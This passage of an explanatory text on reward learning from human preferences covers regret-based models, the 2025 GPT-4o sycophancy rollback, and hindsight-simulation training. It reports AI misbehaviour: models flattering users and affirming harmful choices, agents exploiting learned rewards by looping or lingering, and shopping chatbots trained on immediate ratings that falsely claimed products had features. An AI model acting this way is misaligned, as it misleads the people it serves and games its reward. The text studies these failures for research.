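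In the plain formula, the chance of a wrong choice approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows, but people press the wrong button even on easy pairs. The researchers therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the chance of a wrong choice at or above 5%.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight robotics tasks. On the harder Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned a good deal on most games but never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for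 the computing.

Annotators had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played the same volley over and over. Annotators also needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip, so very short clips wasted their effort. The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame.

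A few results fit the formula poorly. In the driving game Enduro, a standard learning algorithm seldom learns to overtake, because random driving almost never does it. Annotators rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and agents trained on their choices outscored agents trained by the same algorithm on the game's real points. Robots trained on 1,400 labels from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward also did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to give positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward. An annotator who likes a clip because the car is about to overtake is judging what comes after the clip, which the formula doesn't include.

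### Judging where a clip leads

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of an agent's decisions, including where they lead. Their measure is regret, the amount of reward that a clip gives up compared with the best possible play. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

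where $V^*(s)$, the value of a situation, is the total reward that perfect play would still collect from there.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it gets there. One clip shows it moving two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it moving two steps away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
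| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Under the partial-return formula, annotators should split evenly between these clips. If regret replaces summed reward in the formula, 98% should choose the first, which is surely closer to what people would do. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car is racing towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because only the second has been penalized for damage.

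When outcomes depend partly on chance, the general version of regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action, so the best decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. By this measure, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket should rate poorly, because buying the ticket was a mistake. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that instructions may affect which they judge.

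### What summed rewards leave open

Adding a constant to every score is harmless when an episode is a single answer, but it can reverse the goal of a task when the agent controls how long it lasts. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step and the reward model learns +1. The total for every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips stay the same and both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. But under the learned reward, the best policy never reaches the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent stops earning reward.

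Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks because an ending gives away information about the task. A robot that fell over received a penalty and continued, and the Atari agents received no signal that a game had ended. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice also became common because the partial-return formula does badly when episodes vary in length. Regret doesn't have this problem, since a reward of +1 per step would make avoiding the goal the best policy, which would reverse the comparisons.

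They proved more generally that if people chose by regret, unlimited comparisons would always be enough to recover the best policies, but if people chose by partial return, there are tasks where even unlimited comparisons would not be enough. In one of these tasks, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble, with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. Annotators who always pick the clip with more reward rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss third. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second. If annotators instead make more mistakes on close pairs, as Bradley–Terry assumes, their mistakes help, because the error rate shows how large the gaps in reward are.

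### The delivery van experiment

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants learned the rules of a game in which a van crosses a grid of streets. Each move lowers the score by 1 or 2, depending on the road. Coins add 1, roadblocks subtract 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred running into the sheep, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

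Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could check how well each formula predicted people's choices. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, while random guessing would give 0.69. The regret formula typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual choice, and partial return about 54%. Regret was therefore the better predictor, but neither formula predicted a typical choice well. In another test, limited to pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position.

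The researchers also learned reward functions from these choices and trained policies on them. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-perfect driving, although regret usually remained slightly ahead. The comparisons included a second batch meant only to help partial return, and without it, partial return's policies did worse than choosing moves at random.

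This is decent evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but it comes from one small map with predictable moves and from people who had just learned the scoring rules. The gap between the formulas could be larger or smaller in more complicated tasks.

### Annotators who are wrong about the world

Regret-based models of choice assume that annotators recognise the best play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people want AI systems partly for decisions that people can't make well themselves. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure to its right. An annotator who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer a clip of the robot moving left. A learner that interprets this choice as regret and has a correct model of the grid will infer that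 the annotator wants something on the left.

A third proposed formula adds the future reward the annotator expects after the clip to the summed reward within it. The learner estimates both parts, so a mistaken forecast affects the second part and not the reward. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, this method recovered the same goal from two annotators, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around at its edges. It also works if people judge by summed reward only, because the second part is then zero everywhere. If people really judge by regret and have wrong beliefs, none of the three formulas is reliable.

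The extra flexibility requires more data. In the simulation, it took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to recover the reward to within a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same situation speeds this up because the forecasts cancel, but it is often impractical.

Researchers still haven't settled on one formula for how people choose between clips. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, describe partial return as the assumption in most of the literature, and object that an annotator may not know what perfect play looks like. They assume instead that people estimate how well the current policy would carry on after the clip. Their method trains a policy directly from such choices. It beat three alternatives in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead grew as tasks got longer. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025)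 also separates the current policy from the ideal one, arguing that a learner may otherwise mistake a mediocre policy's clips for perfect play.

Evaluators can also compare complete runs instead of clips, so they don't have to predict what happens next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this, citing Knox and colleagues, but acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell which steps in a long run deserve credit.

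### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the success of the partial-return formula needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, start from the fact that regret is also a sum over steps. At each step, an action falls short of the best available action by some amount, possibly zero. The negative of that shortfall is the optimal advantage:

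$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and playing perfectly afterwards. The training formula only needs some quantity that adds up over the clip to predict people's choices. So developers who think they are learning a reward are in fact learning an estimate of the advantage. In the goal example, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

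Whether the mistake matters depends partly on the discount factor, $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 3 two steps away is worth 2.43, more than a reward of 1 now. At $\gamma=0.5$, it is worth 0.75, which is less. Changing $\gamma$ can therefore change the best policy for a genuine reward function.

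If the learned reward is an exact advantage function, discounting doesn't change which actions are best. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the best possible future is worth 0 with or without discounting. Each score already accounts for all of an action's consequences, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step plays perfectly. This is why the wrong formula can produce good agents, and why they learn faster.

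The discount factor matters again if the learned advantage contains errors, which it always will. One possible error is a constant added to every step, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal. Suppose the constant is 1.5, so a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping back and then forward again earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever, while reaching the goal ends the game. At $\gamma=0.5$, the agent still walks to the goal. At $\gamma=0.9$, it steps back and forth near the goal without reaching it. The behaviour changes at a discount factor of about 0.76, although the comparisons are the same for every discount factor.

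Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 training runs on small grids. In each, they compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which did better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total, which determines whether the first agent avoids or seeks endings. Training on clips that continue after the end of an episode, with no further reward, reduced the error. They conclude that the mistake isn't ruinous on average but often adds an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

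*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the mistake by not learning a reward at all. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which favours varied behaviour, the logarithm of the policy's probability for an action can stand in for that action's advantage. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons, much as it does in DPO with single answers.

### Getting stuck on the ladder

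In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a learned reward that depends only on the agent's situation, whereas an advantage also depends on the action. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and care about what follows, the reward learned with the partial-return formula is actually the value of each situation.

A learned reward can differ from an exact advantage function, as it did for an agent trained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. The agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because good outcomes usually follow. The agent climbed up and stayed there. An exact advantage function would have given it a negative reward for every moment it wasted.

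Marklund and colleagues show that this takes little confusion. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 20, each step spent preparing for it gives −1, and after each success the agent waits 100 steps on average before it can try again. The best policy earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward instead gives +1 for preparing, an agent that prepares forever earns 1 per step on the learned reward, while the best policy would earn only 0.21. The agent therefore keeps preparing and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

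Their example depends on a goal the agent can only rarely reach and a promising stage where it can linger, so it doesn't apply to every task. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to longer periods, because annotators reward the minute as progress. They have no evidence that a real system has done this, and a provider would presumably notice if one did.

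### Teaching people to fit the formula

Developers could also keep the formula and change how people judge clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, one group saw the summed reward of each clip, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither, with about 40 people in each group. Seeing either number moved people's choices significantly towards the matching formula. This is mostly a proof of concept, since anyone who could display those numbers would already know the reward.

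In a more practical version, each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then compared clips without help. Both groups followed their formula more closely than an untrained group did. But the reward functions learned from the summed-reward group's choices were worse than those learned from the untrained group's. The paper attributes this to gaps in what summed rewards can reveal, so people's choices can match the formula exactly and still leave out information the learner needs.

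People who were trained on regret in the van game and then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship, made choices no closer to regret than untrained people did. The trained group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Untrained people's choices already matched regret more closely than the choices of people trained on summed reward matched summed reward, which supports the 2022 finding.

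The easiest change was to the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first alternative produced a small but significant shift towards summed reward, and the second produced no significant shift. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with. They wanted people to judge by outcomes, but the wording moved them significantly towards judging decisions. With nine or ten people per group, these results are rough, but they add to the evidence that annotators' choices depend on the wording of the question as well as on what they want.

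### The same formula on single answers

When the action is a language model's complete reply, each clip is one step long and the sum in the formula has a single term. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the discount factor then drops out of the formula, so preference data cannot show what it should be. The developers of InstructGPT and similar chatbots train the policy as a contextual bandit, which in effect sets the discount factor to 0, even though people use these models in long conversations. Knox and colleagues call that choice unexplained.

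One justification for picking the highest-scoring reply each turn is to read the scores as advantages. If annotators judge a reply by where it takes the conversation, the reward model has learned the long-run merit of each reply, and picking the best one each turn is right for any discount factor. The code and the resulting policy are the same whether the scores are read as rewards or advantages. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to feedback on intermediate steps of reasoning, which is hard to justify if annotators judge only the reward within each step.

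That defence relies on annotators' forecasts. Suppose a student asks for help with a problem, and a full solution is worth 1 now and nothing later, while a hint is worth nothing now and 2 later. An annotator who thinks only about the present picks the solution, and one who thinks ahead picks the hint. The label doesn't record whether the annotator was thinking ahead. Even an annotator who thinks ahead is guessing, because they never see what the student does next. The van experiment doesn't show how well people make such forecasts about text, since its participants knew the rules and could trace the route.

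Clips include later situations that the agent's own actions produced, so a reward model trained on them can learn how those situations compare. Comparisons of single answers don't show this, because they determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. This matters in a conversation, where the policy's first reply influences the next prompt. If replies to a grateful user happen to score around 6 and replies to a user who is still confused around 2, a policy trained on the total score can gain about 4 points by steering the user towards gratitude, even though no annotator compared the two situations.

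The multi-turn training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* averages the scores of all the policy's replies in a conversation. Averaging keeps a policy from raising its score just by prolonging the conversation, but it doesn't make scores from different points in the conversation comparable. Score levels at each point depend on how the reward model generalises from its training data, which may or may not be sensible.

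Knox and colleagues showed in 2022 that regret and summed reward give identical predictions when two clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and both end the task. Comparing two versions of a product description comes close to this if the customer wants only a description and then leaves. The annotator has nothing to forecast, so both ways of judging favour the same version. A conversation can also qualify if the user's next message doesn't depend on the earlier dialogue (the no-dynamics assumption). The conversation then splits into separate one-turn problems, as *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) points out for systems that choose which language model should answer each turn.

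## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Most of the annotators described so far judged answers to other people's questions, but ChatGPT users can rate answers to their own with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward in training a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this behaviour, in which a model affirms what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

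### The launch and the withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) three days later. The second explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight on each shape how the model behaves.

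The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding the reward signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describes a contest between several candidate versions. Users preferred the answers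 of the winner, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some thought its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics. It relied on the metrics, which it later called the wrong decision.

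OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

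### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI was unsure why the update had made the model more sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have done so in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

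Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and changing nothing else. Neither of its accounts reports such an experiment.

A combined cause would at least explain why separate tests looked fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief and the combined reward scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees. Two changes each cut that lead by 0.6. The starting policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, and the drift penalty β is 0.2.

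| Changes made | Lead of the correction | How often the best policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Either one | 0.4 | 5.5% |
| Both | −0.2 | 54% |

With either change alone, training still makes the policy agree far less often than it did at the start. With both changes, the lead changes sign and training makes the policy agree more often.

### Rating an answer to your own question

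A ChatGPT user who asks about a business plan can click thumbs-up as soon as the answer appears, long before the plan succeeds or fails. The click records how the answer felt to read. If praise feels better than criticism, a policy that earns reward from clicks will learn to praise. In its first account of the update, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Researchers have also run experiments in which people rate advice before and after learning its consequences.

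The user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down also sees only one answer, so they never compare a flattering reply with a blunter one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is worse when the rater also wrote the prompt, as these users did, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will prefer an answer that shares it too. Independent annotators would sometimes recognize the error. The conjecture is plausible, but they didn't test it.

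### When a small bias towards agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation makes such a bias larger. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers that the starting policy writes. Because the ideal policy reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, the new share is

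$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting ones. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If training is light, meaning that β is large, the condition becomes simpler: agreement grows when agreeing answers have the higher average score.

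That gap in scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that annotators pick the agreeing answer and average them over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, this average equals the difference between the mean scores of the agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula fits badly, the bias toward agreeing answers has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

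If annotators pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, the reward gap is about 0.20. At β = 0.1, a policy that agreed with the false claim half the time before training will agree 88% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 7% of the time. A model that is already confident of the facts is therefore harder to train into agreeing with false claims.

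Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections, because in log odds one 99-to-1 loss outweighs nine 60-to-40 wins. Very light training (β above about 10) would therefore slightly reduce agreement. At β = 0.2, a policy that started by agreeing half the time would agree 87% of the time, because stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring agreeing answers. A developer who checked only a lightly trained model would miss this increase.

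To see how common such gaps are, the researchers asked factual questions in which a simulated user added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a different model's answers. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

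On most prompts these reward models favoured the correction, and optimising against them made the model more truthful, so training on human preferences doesn't always produce flattery. Still, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts than the model it started from. The 30–40% figure is rough because the researchers got the two kinds of answer by giving the model opposite instructions, which may have changed its tone as well as its verdict, and because at least one prompt, about the model's favourite colour, has no correct answer.

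They also derived the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing. On prompts with a false claim, it subtracts

$$\lambda=\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the score of every agreeing answer, whenever $m_1$ is the larger. In the 55% example λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap exactly. This needs a program that can detect agreement during training, and agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer selects only the facts that suit the user. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways it misses. The penalty also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting policy already had.

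### People prefer answers that take their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines advice about personal life, where there is often no fact to check. The 11 models tested, from seven developers, affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all of these posters behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

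They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

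| Effect of the flattering reply | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Neither making the reply less chatty nor saying that a human had written it significantly changed these effects on people's judgment.

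Even so, participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% better, trusted their source more, and, where Cheng and colleagues report the figure, were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are closer to thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback than to pairwise comparisons. A company that trained a model on them would be training it to give the kind of reply that made people less willing to apologise.

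The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one live chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a user who refused to apologise may sometimes have been right. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after one conversation and did not track what they did later.

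### Sycophancy before and after the update

The thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT was sycophantic before OpenAI added it. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and it sided with users, as did models from six other developers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT went back to a version from late March after the withdrawal, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The April version was online for only about four days, so it can't account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer.

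Ordinary pairwise comparisons can also train a model to flatter. Earlier work that Shapira and colleagues cite found that annotators favour answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Choosing between release candidates adds further pressure, because launching the version users like best is best-of-n sampling on whole models. This would favour flattery even if no thumbs data had gone into training.

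OpenAI's first remedy was to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because HH also did better on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than a click. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, block launches over personality or honesty problems even when user trials look good, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

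GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In training it, OpenAI graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal. This method resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived, but it targets sycophancy in general, not just agreement with false claims. Outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 handled mental health conversations better. Some users found it cold, so OpenAI made it friendlier and reported that sycophancy had not risen in internal tests. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them protested.

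The problem has also appeared outside OpenAI. *When the market asks no price* reports that on ELEPHANT, a test presented at a 2026 conference, language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A model that does this tells each side what it wants to hear, whoever is right. Cheng and colleagues finished testing their 11 models in August 2025, so their figures may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

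## Rating advice before and after its consequences are known

The thumbs-up clicks behind the GPT-4o update recorded what users thought of an answer before they had acted on it. One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested this with chatbots that advise people on purchases. A language model predicts what would happen after the advice, and the rating comes after that prediction, so the method doesn't have to wait for the results of real purchases.

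### Foresight value and hindsight value

Foresight value is the benefit a user expects when the conversation ends. Hindsight value is the benefit judged from the outcome. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, such as which features each TV has, and $EU(s,z)$ the benefit to expect if the world is $s$ and the user acts on $z$. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big],$$

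where $b$ is the user's own belief about the world and $W$ is the belief of a world model, a separate predictor that doesn't see the conversation.

The state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does next. In foresight value it also determines how well the user expects things to go, so an adviser can raise foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. It can raise hindsight value only by getting the user to do something that the world model predicts will turn out well.

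In an example from *RLHS*, a customer wants the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot knows the prices and features, but the customer doesn't. TV A costs $1,860 and TV C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. TV B costs $1,010, with no resolution specified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase −1 if it lacks what the customer needs. If it has what the customer needs, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which the chatbot mentions only A.

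| Advice | Purchase | Benefit the customer expects | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K and is the cheapest (false) | B, $1,010 | 1 | −1 |
| C is the cheapest with 8K (true) | C, $1,438 | 1 | 1 |
| A has 8K (true, but C goes unmentioned) | A, $1,860 | 1 | 0.77 |

A customer who rates the chatbot straight away has no reason to prefer the honest answer about C. If anything, the false answer looks better, because it seems to save $428.

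The incentive is stronger when no TV has 8K. A customer given an honest answer then buys nothing and expects a benefit of 0, while one given a false answer expects 1 and gets −1. If customers compared the two conversations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these benefits as scores, 73% would prefer the false answer before the purchase and 73% would prefer the honest one afterwards. Liang and colleagues show such a case, where the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three TVs had 8K when none did.

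### Training in simulated shops

Liang and colleagues built three simulated settings: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each one, the chatbot had information about three options, each with a price and eight features. A language model played a customer with one requirement. The training data came from the following steps:

1. The customer asks the chatbot questions, then picks an option or leaves.
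2. The world model reveals whether the chosen option meets the requirement.
3. The customer, having dealt with two rival chatbots, picks the one that gave better service.

These choices are ordinary pairwise comparisons, so the rest of the training is standard. Liang and colleagues used them to train a reward model for PPO or used them directly in DPO. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices the simulated customers made without step 2.

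The chatbots were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Llama 3.1 (70 billion) simulated the customers and predicted the outcomes. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons. The table shows the marketplace results for Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When customers chose | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
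| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed. Nearly all of them were very satisfied with the service. Hindsight training made the chatbots much more useful, but their average score of 0.18 was only slightly better than the score for buying nothing.

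The training also affected answers that had nothing to do with shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings in the marketplace, but was 58% after hindsight training.

### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested the Llama 3 chatbots with 200 participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots through a menu of prepared questions and answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

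| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. (Regret here is the buyer's own wish to undo the purchase. In the delivery-van experiments it was a calculated shortfall from the best possible play.)

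The study shows that people change their ratings when they learn that a chatbot misled them. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, since the whole session took about five minutes and nobody had to live with the product. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable purchase would not have found out.

Feedback based only on the option a customer chose can also miss bad advice. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got a dishwasher with adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper one. A fuller version of the method, called oracle hindsight, also reveals the features of the options the customer didn't choose. This information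 is easy to provide in a simulation, but real buyers rarely get it.

### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be very accurate. It isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot's words can't make its forecasts more optimistic. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own small model, the real benefit after PPO training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

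This argument covers errors that the chatbot could cause by persuasion, but not existing errors that it could exploit by steering customers. If the simulator overrates one brand of TV, the chatbot can earn more reward by recommending that brand, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model. There was little room for this in the simulated shops, because the outcome depended on a short list of features. Predicting how a career change will work out leaves far more room for error.

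The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that if it stops after $N$ steps, the difference in benefit between two pieces of advice can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

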